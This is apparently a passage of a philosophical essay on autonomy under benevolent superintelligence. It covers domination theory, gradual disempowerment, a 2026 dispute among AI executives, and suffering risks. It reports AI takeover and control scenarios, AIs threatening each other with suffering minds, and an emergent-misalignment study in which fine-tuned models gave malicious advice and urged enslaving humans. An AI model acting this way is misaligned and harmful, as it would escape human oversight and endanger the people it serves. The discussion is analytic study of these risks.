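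| Steps ahead | Squares the caged hen can reach | Caged hen's empowerment | Squares the loose hen can reach | Loose hen's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.6 bits | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 13 | 3.7 bits |
| 10 | 4 | 2 bits | 221 | 7.8 bits |
| 100 | 4 | 2 bits | 20,201 | 14.3 bits |

The cage makes little difference to the score one step ahead and a large difference 100 steps ahead, so a score can't be interpreted without its time horizon. The score also depends on the size of the squares. If each square were half as wide, the caged hen would have 16 squares and 4 bits. The loose hen would need 20 steps to cover the distance she now covers in 10, and she would have 9.7 bits. The difference between their scores would still be nearly 6 bits, but the ratio would fall from almost four to about two and a half. Subtracting scores is therefore a safer way to compare them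 than dividing them.

Empowerment also distinguishes having control from having options. Suppose a hen can push one of two panels, one to open the gate to the yard and the other to open the gate to the barn. If the panels always work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If the wrong gate opens one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits. If the gates open at random, she has 0 bits, even though she still reaches the yard half the time.

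The measure does not depend on whether any of the situations are good. Turning one of the cage's four squares into a nest adds nothing to the caged hen's score, although hens will work hard to reach a nest before laying. A light switch adds 1 bit, as much as doubling the floor space. Danger lowers the score surprisingly little. If a fox kills the loose hen within ten steps half the time, wherever she goes, her empowerment is half of 7.8, or 3.9 bits, still almost twice the caged hen's. The caged hen would score higher only if the loose hen's chance of being killed were above about three in four.

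The score also stays the same if a farmer could lock up the loose hen at any moment but never does. It describes one agent at a time, so it does not show whether a flock or a herd governs its own territory.

### Sovereignty and citizenship in *Zoopolis*

Territorial self-rule is central to *Zoopolis* (2011), by the writer Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka. They accept that all animals with feelings have basic rights, including rights not to be killed, confined or owned. They argue that people also have different duties to different groups of animals, just as they have different duties to fellow citizens and to foreigners. They propose three kinds of political status for animals.

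Donaldson and Kymlicka would treat wild animals as sovereign communities. They consider these animals competent to run their own lives because the animals can find food, avoid danger and raise young, and mostly avoid people. Humans would not be allowed to take their land or manage them like a colony. Humans could give limited help, such as rescuing an animal or stopping a disease, if it left the community in charge of its own life.

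In Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory, domesticated animals would be citizens because people brought them into human society and made them dependent on it. The theory draws on work about people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can take part in decisions with help from companions who know them well enough to interpret what they want. A dog can likewise show where it wants to walk and whom it likes. As citizens, domesticated animals would have a right to live among people, to receive care and to have their interests count in public decisions. People could take some of a hen's eggs as her contribution to society, but could not slaughter her when she stopped laying.

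Animals such as rats, pigeons and urban foxes live among people without belonging to human society. They would be "denizens", with a right to stay but fewer claims to care.

Sovereignty is the more doubtful idea. The philosopher Oscar Horta objected in 2013 that most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully, so their communities resemble failed states, where outsiders may have a duty to intervene. Donaldson and Kymlicka treat predation and food shortages as part of the life these animals are adapted to, and they worry that constant rescue would turn the wild into a zoo. Their position gives a good reason not to clear a forest, but a less convincing one to withhold help that would spare many animals pain without changing how they live.

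In *Animal rights*, Ladwig (2015) accepts that domesticated animals have an interest in membership of society, but denies that this extends to active political participation, because they cannot understand the norms that citizenship involves. This objection seems right about the word "citizen", though animals could still have most of the practical protections of citizenship under another name.

If people adopted the proposal, chickens would have far more autonomy and probably better welfare. Their population, now in the billions, would fall sharply because few farmers would raise birds they could not kill.

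## Human freedom under a benevolent AI

People usually picture human life under a benevolent AI as the life of a pet in a good home. The comparison goes back at least to 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach interviewed Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, for *Life* magazine. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," the quotation ended. Minsky later disputed the article's quotations, at least those about how soon such machines would arrive.

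Some people like the idea of being looked after by an AI. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said that people want to "be the family pet and be taken care of all the time". A loved dog has plenty of food, medical care and company, so a similar human life under an AI would score well on welfare but badly on autonomy. Philosophers who dispute whether freedom matters to animals mostly agree that it matters to people.

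### Pettit's account of domination

Pettit works in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and treats slavery as the opposite of freedom. Republicans in this tradition think a slave is plainly unfree even if his kindly master never interferes, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave has to keep him in a good mood. On the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, a person is free as long as nobody prevents her from doing what she wants, so this slave would be free.

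In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit writes that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Even a careful, loving decision is arbitrary if nothing forces the person making it to respect the interests of those affected, as they themselves judge those interests.

Interference can therefore occur without domination, and domination without interference. Pettit imagines a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and asks the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the man asks for the key tonight, the friend interferes by refusing, but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms and can end the arrangement. A rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes does not interfere with it, but still dominates it, because the rider can pull the reins at any time.

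| Who holds the power | Interferes? | Can the other side check the power? | Dominates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh master | Often | No | Yes |
| Kind master | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Friend with the key | Yes | Yes, by asking for it back | No |
| Democratic government | Yes | Yes, through courts and elections | No, or not much |
| Friendly superintelligence | Perhaps never | Probably not | Yes |

Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree. An employer who can fire employees without giving a reason dominates them less than a slave owner dominates slaves, since employees can quit.

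### Sparrow's argument

The table's last row draws on *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023). Researchers who worry about superintelligence have often asked how to make it "friendly", meaning that it would care about human interests and continue to do so. Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and leave them unfree, because it could interfere in any of their choices and they could not stop it.

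Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when this was good for people. For Pettit, power is compatible with freedom when people can effectively contest its use, and good intentions do not give them a way to do so.

The AI might also ask people what they want and then do it, like a civil service that leaves lawmaking to the public. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, but he thinks a government has to be "hostage to reason", so citizens it fails to convince must be able to check it and ultimately overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so it would listen to people only as long as it chose to.

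Designers might instead fix the AI's motives so that it would never want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but argues that the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI could not act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something so limited would still be an agent. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the AI's idea of what is good for people differed from their own.

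This last answer is the least convincing, because it counts a power that its holder will certainly never use. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that counting such powers implies everyone is already unfree, since any large group of citizens could gang up on a neighbor if they all wanted to. Defenders of Pettit can reply that an unorganized crowd is not yet an agent with any power over the neighbor. That reply helps with neighbors but not with AI, because a single superintelligence, or a million copies with the same aims, would not have to organize first.

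Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", by which citizens are free if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is rich and the other poor. People could not do this with a superintelligence. They would have reason to pander to it, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying how it might react. However, the test relies on the assumption that people who feel equal usually are, and an AI that reshaped people to feel at ease would pass it without giving up any power.

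In Sparrow's view, domination would be bad even if the AI stayed kind forever. The AI might also stop being kind, and this is a worse problem for humanity than for a pet because humanity would be exposed to the risk for much longer. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a kind keeper turns cruel. A dog that lives 12 years has about a 99% chance of never experiencing this, while humanity would have only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years.

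Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he wants them to see the prospect as a threat. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility should reconsider whether to do AI research.

### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests this argument by applying it to another being far more powerful than humans. Slightly condensed, the reply goes as follows:

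1. Sparrow assumes that people should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere in their choices, without their having any control over its power, dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way, so people should not want one to exist.
5. God could interfere in this way too, so by the same reasoning people should not want God to exist.
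6. Anyone who does want God to exist must therefore reject one of the premises.

Step 6 also applies to atheists, since someone can hope that there is a God without believing it. Luck assumes only that God is at least as powerful, knowing and good as the friendly AI would be. God must be able to intervene in the world but need not ever have done so.

Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons also apply to a perfectly good God. A God who overrides people's choices for their benefit still acts outside their control. Nobody could remove God from power or meet God as an equal. The comparison also weakens Sparrow's point about agency. Believers usually hold that God cannot want to do wrong, yet they regard God as an agent, so an AI that could not want to harm people might be one too.

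Luck suggests giving up the first premise. In one imagined future, humanity has a friendly superintelligence that can never act against human interests. New technologies make people decadent and fearful, and they set out to destroy or enslave every other civilization in the galaxy. In a second, otherwise identical future, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops them. Only the second AI dominates humanity, but the second future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while leaving room for someone to stop them when that is right.

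Parents are a more ordinary example. The philosopher Anca Gheaus has argued that parents unavoidably dominate their children, and that removing their power to do so would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks families should keep such domination to a minimum.

The parallel with God seems to hold on the narrow point that both beings would dominate people, but it is less useful for deciding whether to build a superintelligence. God is good by definition in Luck's argument, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and other people would have to verify that it was. Companies also have a choice about what to build, while God's existence is not up to anyone. Someone could consistently hope for a perfectly good God and refuse to build a powerful machine that is probably good.

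Some people would also accept step 5. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God, so Luck's argument gives him no reason to reject Sparrow's.

The story about the galaxy shows that domination can be justified when the alternative is an atrocity, but not that it is harmless. Laws also stop people from committing atrocities, and citizens can contest laws. Luck would have to say that humanity had become corrupt enough to repeal such laws. That may be true of the imagined humans, but it is a poor reason to give up control in advance. Parental power usually ends when the child grows up, and courts can remove a child from a cruel home, whereas a superintelligence might never give up its power.

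Luck claims less than the paper's title might suggest. Luck accepts that building a friendly superintelligence "may well be very bad", but not because of the lost freedom, provided that the right kind of agent holds the power. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be that kind of agent, so the two philosophers are closer than they first appear. Sparrow seems right that people would be unfree, though Luck also seems right that something else could matter more.

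### Losing control without a takeover

Both philosophers imagine an AI that already has power over everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power.

Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people for work and thinking. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labor. Shops sell coffee because people have money to spend on it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

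If AI systems did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, this second kind of influence would fade. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Voters could in principle intervene, but the companies could spend their growing profits to shape policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

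The American horse lost its place in a similar way, as the need for its work fell. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, but the argument is that these advantages would weaken as human work became less necessary.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose influence. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of income fell from nearly all to a tenth, people would be about twice as rich but would direct only a tenth of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though measured wealth is high.

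Relative disempowerment would not necessarily involve domination. In Pettit's theory only an agent can dominate, and a market that has stopped responding to people is not an agent. Humanity could therefore permanently lose control of its future without being dominated. Conversely, a superintelligence that left people to run their own affairs would still dominate them.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence about how governments behave when they do not need to tax their citizens' work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil tend to be less democratic. Using data over much longer periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported in 2011 that oil did not seem to make countries less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. Its example is mildly encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI replaces most workers,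 although Norway's government still needed Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army.

A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, doubts that civilization was organized around human flourishing even before AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on this, however. They concede that markets have supported terrible trades, and claim only that societies relied on humans, so those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises the more serious objection that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment and political turmoil could interrupt AI development, perhaps while people still had enough influence to change course.

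In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) worries that people could lose control even to an AI that acts entirely in their interests. As AI advice improves, ignoring it means accepting worse results, so people hand over one decision after another. For example, Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But a car that put its passenger's safety above everything else might refuse to drive to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night.

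People who stop making decisions may also lose the ability to make them. Krook cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who think less critically may trust AI more to begin with, so it is weak evidence of a permanent decline in ability.

Krook's claim that no reward could make up for lost autonomy is an assumption with weak support. Slave owners in the American South said that their slaves were happy, and Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The owners had mistaken misery for contentment, which is a good reason to distrust a powerful party's reports about those in its care, but it does not follow that nobody under another's control can be happy.

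The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* likewise predicts that people will gradually become dependent on AI, much as wolves became dogs. It says this is far more likely than extinction, partly because an AI would need humans to pay its server bills and fix its cables. Humans would lose that protection once robots could do the repairs.

### Whether people would lose more than pets do

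Cochrane thought that freedom matters less to dogs than to people because people can form and revise their own idea of a good life. People can also object that a rule is unfair, propose a different one and organize others, while a dog behind a closed door can whine but can do none of these things. Pettit's theory is about power that is accountable to people's own judgments. Humans could lose this accountability, which pets never had.

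Being able to speak would help humans in some ways. A vet has to guess where a dog hurts, whereas an AI could ask a person, so people might well receive better care than any pet. But an AI could listen to people without giving them a say in its decisions. Krook's main example shows this difference, though Krook uses it to make another point.

From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears lived under a conservatorship, an arrangement in which a court gives someone else control over an adult's affairs. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule, while she continued to perform around the world. In June 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back, and the court ended the arrangement that November. Spears called the conservatorship abusive, so it is a poor model of benevolent control, but it does show that contesting power requires more than the ability to speak. She had that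 ability for all 13 years, but she needed a judge with authority over her father to end the arrangement.

A dog has some protection of this kind, because in many countries its owner has to obey laws against cruelty and a neighbor can call the police. A superintelligence would have no authority above it. In that respect, people would be more exposed to their keeper's whims than a dog is in a country with good animal protection laws.

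Some people would lose less freedom than others. Billions already live under governments that they cannot vote out, and some of them might welcome a kinder ruler. But human dictators grow old, and they need soldiers and officials who may stop obeying. A superintelligence might not age or depend on anyone's obedience. Overall, people seem to have much more freedom to lose than pets do, even if the AI treated them as well as pets are treated.

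### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, later published as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). Ball urged listeners to reject the industry's widespread belief that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. Ball said people hold this belief because they share "the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”* (2026).

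On November 25, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). According to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. He had also said that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

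Mills contrasted these views with statements by rivals, who had not named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Elon Musk had recently repeated his view that humans will become "like pet Labradors", which is close to what Minsky said in 1970.

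Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, as Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He accused Axios of blurring the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

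He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

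The two sides' stated positions are not far apart, since both want humans to stay in charge and both sell systems that do more and more on their own. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks makes sense for any single decision. A city that allows driverless cars can ban them again, so the cars do not dominate anyone. But gradual disempowerment is the concern that thousands of such decisions, each reasonable and reversible, add up until people depend on AI too heavily to reverse any of them. Amodei did say it might make sense to slow or stop automation that threatens severe job losses, or that lets AI build its own successors without enough human supervision.

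The historian Harari told an interviewer that his biggest fear was that within 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People who cannot follow a decision about finance or politics cannot effectively contest it, even if they keep the legal right to do so.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This at least addresses Sparrow's concern, because he argues that the gap in power itself makes people unfree, however friendly the AI is.

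The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for a proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
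- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is close to Pettit's requirement that people be able to check any power over them. The word "always" would rule out the AI that Luck prefers, which could overrule humanity to prevent an atrocity.

Human control of AI would not by itself make most people free. If a few officials or executives commanded a superintelligence that nobody else could resist, they would dominate everyone else. Burnham proposes that "elected governments serving the public" should shape AI's future, but this would protect people only where voters can still remove their government.

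## Suffering risks: futures worse than extinction

*S-risks*, an overview by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, mentions a permanent totalitarian dictatorship as one possible outcome worse than extinction. Researchers who study suffering risks, or s-risks, often consider outcomes on a larger scale.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define a suffering risk as one "where an adverse outcome would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Unlike extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer, such an outcome would keep its victims alive, perhaps in enormous numbers. Headcount and lineage survival do not measure this harm, and by those measures such a future might even count as a success.

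If the victims were digital minds (computer programs with feelings), even a complete record of human lives would not include them. For example, ten billion healthy, free people could live off the work of ten trillion programs in constant distress.

The idea that an individual can suffer a fate worse than death is familiar. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated incontinence, needing a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. Those ratings were largely predictions, and people often cope with disability better than they expect. Stronger evidence is that some people who are already suffering seek euthanasia where the law allows it.

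Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (2017), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming but larger in scope. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. A thousand times today's number of chickens would mean one bird for every five or six square meters of land on Earth, which helps explain why most of the scenarios involve space settlement or computers. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of those minds were in agony, the victims would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by nearly 100,000 to one.

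Almost everyone else in that example could be happy. Sotala and Gloor call the example an *astronomical suffering outcome*. In a *net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones across everyone who will ever live. Someone who thinks happy lives can make up for miserable ones might accept either of the first two outcomes for the sake of a better future later, but not the third.

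### By-products, malice and nature

Baumann sorts suffering risks by cause, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same three groups:

- Incidental s-risks are by-products. Somebody pursues another aim, such as cheap labor or scientific knowledge, and the most efficient method causes suffering.
- Agential s-risks come from deliberate harm. The motive might be sadism, hatred or revenge, or the harm might be a tactic in a conflict.
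- Natural s-risks need no one to cause them. Wild animals might be suffering on a great many planets, for example.

If people settled other planets and stocked them with wildlife, the animals' hunger and disease would count as incidental rather than natural suffering, because people had brought them there. Horta and Rozas suggest in *Animals and Longtermism* that the expansion of wild animal suffering may already have begun. Baumann worries less about natural s-risks than about the other two kinds, because nobody has found life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering.

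Baumann also warns that the known scenarios together may cover only a small part of the risk. A medieval scholar, for example, could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. The warning is fair, but unknown scenarios make the total risk very hard to estimate.

### Factory farming as a precedent

Farmers raised fast-growing chickens in crowded sheds to make meat cheaper, not to hurt the birds. The chickens could not resist or bargain. Most buyers never saw the sheds, and very few take into account the hours of pain in an average chicken's life. Baumann (2017) concludes that technological capacity and indifference are together enough to cause suffering on a vast scale.

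Slavery, into which ships carried nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic, followed a similar logic. Slaveholders mostly wanted labor, and they permitted the suffering because they gave little moral weight to the people they enslaved. Chickens are the closer model for victims that a dominant power does not recognize as victims, because chickens, unlike enslaved people, cannot revolt, escape or describe what has happened to them.

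Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful view from Ben West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy" and will stop farming animals once growing meat from cells is cheaper. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for forced labor. But on this view, the animals' fate depends on which method is cheapest. The forum post *Longtermism and animal farming trajectories* warns that waiting for technology to end animal farming could set a dangerous precedent, because some later moral problem may have no technical fix. People who gave up animal farming only to save money would have no more reason than before to avoid the next cheap method that hurts someone.

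### Whether an AI would farm people

People keep chickens for meat and eggs, but a superintelligence would probably have no comparable use for human bodies. It would not eat meat, and a person takes about 18 years to grow up and sleeps for a third of the day. Human workers might be useful until robots could do their jobs, and an AI with no scruples could force them to work in the meantime. After that, people would be more like the American horses that tractors replaced.

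*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) lists "exploiting humans as resources" among the things an uncontrolled AI might do, along with killing people who are in its way. An indifferent AI seems more likely to kill people than to exploit them. Factory farming is therefore good evidence that a dominant power can ignore suffering on a huge scale, but weak evidence that humans would be the ones suffering.

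The closest counterpart to the broiler in an AI economy might be a digital mind, because it would produce something useful. If pain were the most efficient way to guide an artificial worker, as it may be for animals, a superintelligence might build enormous numbers of workers that feel it. Sotala and Gloor call these "suffering subroutines". They add that such workers might not feel happiness. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. Positive emotions might therefore be of little use in workers built to obey.

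The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines human minds copied into computers and made to work without rest. The economist Robin Hanson expects such copies to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor point out that this depends on happiness and productivity coinciding. Nobody knows whether happy copies would be the most productive, and in broiler chickens, fast growth did not coincide with good health.

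An AI might also cause suffering to learn something. It could simulate people in enough detail that they were conscious, study their behavior, and then delete them. It might simulate the evolution of life, including all the animals that starve, to estimate how common rival civilizations are. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Humans might do something similar for fun. Players of an ordinary computer game can kill thousands of characters, which would be monstrous if the characters had feelings.

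All of this assumes that software can suffer, which philosophers dispute. If suffering requires something rare, such as a particular kind of self-awareness, an AI could easily build useful workers that don't suffer. An indifferent AI would probably create suffering by accident if very simple programs can suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide grants that suffering digital workers are unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that work well without pain.

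### Threats between AI systems

Daniel retells an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* that shows how someone could torture a digital mind without being a sadist. A technician wants a copy of a woman's mind to run her household, but the copy refuses. The technician, who cares only about getting the copy to obey, speeds up its time so that it endures months of solitary confinement in a few seconds.

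Powerful AI systems might treat each other's interests in a similar way. Suppose one AI cares about suffering and another does not. The second could create miserable minds, or threaten to, until the first gave up some territory. Threats are most useful if the other side usually gives in, but sometimes it won't. The AI that made the threat then has a reason to carry it out if it wants its next threat to be believed.

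Conflict could also begin by mistake. In an example from DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If neither can check the other's commitment in time, both may commit, and their demands would add up to 120%. DiGiovanni studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, if fighting would leave each AI with a fifth of the resource, they could agree in advance to settle clashing demands by taking two-fifths each.

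One advantage is that the two AIs would not have to agree on what is fair. But if a clash would do less damage, each has more reason to make a high demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, lists this among the obstacles, along with the risk that an AI could look tough by refusing such a deal.

Baumann suggests a related precaution called a surrogate goal. Designers would give an AI an extra goal about something harmless, such as keeping a certain rock from being painted blue. If an enemy then threatened to paint the rock instead of threatening to create miserable minds, nobody would get hurt even if it carried out the threat. The difficulty is convincing the enemy that the AI cares as much about the rock as about its real goals.

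### Malice as a side effect of training

Recent experiments on language models have made it seem somewhat more likely that an AI could want to hurt people for its own sake, even though few developers would build one on purpose. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, the team calls this effect "emergent misalignment" and reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

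A model can become misaligned even when its training data contains nothing harmful. In another experiment on the same page, a researcher trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, only to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the questions from the original study.

These results show that training can produce malicious behavior nobody asked for, but a nasty answer to a test question is far from a settled desire to cause pain, and none of these models had the power to act on what it wrote. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the organization is now mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering, including outside conflicts. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished work on whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

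The same review describes a partial remedy called "inoculation prompting". During training, researchers add an instruction that openly asks for the bad trait, then remove the instruction when training ends. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behavior, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change, and the trait appears much less often in later use.

### Near misses

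On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering, explores "near misses", in which an AI almost shares human values. Such an AI would care about minds, unlike one that cared only about making paperclips, but it might get something important wrong.

In the simplest example, engineers give an AI a perfect description of human values and program it to maximize the score, but a flipped sign makes it minimize the score instead. A more accurate description would then make the result worse. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, since engineers can add checks. But researchers at OpenAI once made an error of this kind. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, they meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug trained it to produce that text instead.

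In a second, slightly more realistic example, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but it gets the design of their brains a little wrong, and vast numbers of them live with depression or anxiety. Their suffering would be much less intense than in the first case because the AI is not trying to cause it.

Tomasik uses rough arithmetic to show why adding a concern for suffering to an AI could backfire. Suppose an ordinary future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that tried to minimize suffering could prevent at most that millionth, whereas one with the sign flipped would create the full amount:

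expected suffering with the goal = chance of a flip × 1

expected suffering without it = 0.000001

The goal therefore does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. Both numbers are hypothetical. The example shows only that when an outcome is already rare, trying to prevent it can do little good, while a flip could do great harm.

On this reasoning, better alignment research could at first make near misses more likely. With no such research, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with human values, and with perfect research they would match. The danger peaks somewhere in between, and it is unclear which side of the peak we are on. But Tomasik doubts that near misses are clearly worse than other failures. An AI that roughly understood human values might avoid the worst agonies, while an AI built to make paperclips would have no reason to avoid simulating them.

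Even an AI that faithfully copied human values could preserve bad ones. Some Victorians opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. Leighton and Veldran argue that an AI aligned with today's values might scale up factory farming and lock it in. This danger seems more plausible than a flipped sign in the AI's objective, because it requires no mistake by the engineers.

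Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed keeping a full description of human values out of an AI, so that a small error could not turn that description into a plan for the worst possible world. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering focused AI safety*, argues more broadly that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one specific good outcome. A fallback goal that takes over when the main one fails might help, but if that goal were reducing suffering, rivals could exploit it by threatening to cause more.

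### How likely they are

Published estimates of AI risk rarely separate suffering from death. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, "e.g., human extinction", if AI could outperform humans at every task. Because "extremely bad" could also cover a future in which everyone lives in misery, the survey doesn't show which outcome respondents had in mind.

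Writers on s-risks have mostly compared the likelihood of s-risks and extinction without giving numbers. In 2017 Daniel called s-risks "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, and Sotala and Gloor called the probabilities comparable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later guide says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. 80,000 Hours agrees but describes its view as a guess.

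The disagreement is partly about definitions. 80,000 Hours considers it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, possibly far more than Earth has ever seen, because far more individuals may be alive. Its low estimate applies only to futures so bad that extinction would be better. A future can easily meet Sotala and Gloor's definition without being that bad.

The main reason to expect few such futures is that almost everyone wants happiness and almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake. Carl Shulman adds that a civilization might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering take equal amounts of energy, even a slight preference for pleasure could result in more happiness than suffering overall. Such a future could still contain an appalling amount of suffering.

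On the other side, a 2026 essay published by 80,000 Hours argues that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history and then stopped thirty years ago. Baumann argues that s-risks could come about in many unrelated ways, so the total chance may be significant even if each scenario is improbable. Twenty independent scenarios with a 0.1% chance each would add up to about 2%. But the scenarios are not independent, because most of them require digital minds that can suffer. If such minds are impossible, so are most of the scenarios.

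Daniel rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to be religious. He says concern about s-risks rests on technologies many experts already take seriously. This is a reasonable defense of studying s-risks, but it doesn't establish how likely they are. The evidence so far seems to support only the estimate that they are less likely than extinction, by an unknown factor.

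### Whether good lives can outweigh them

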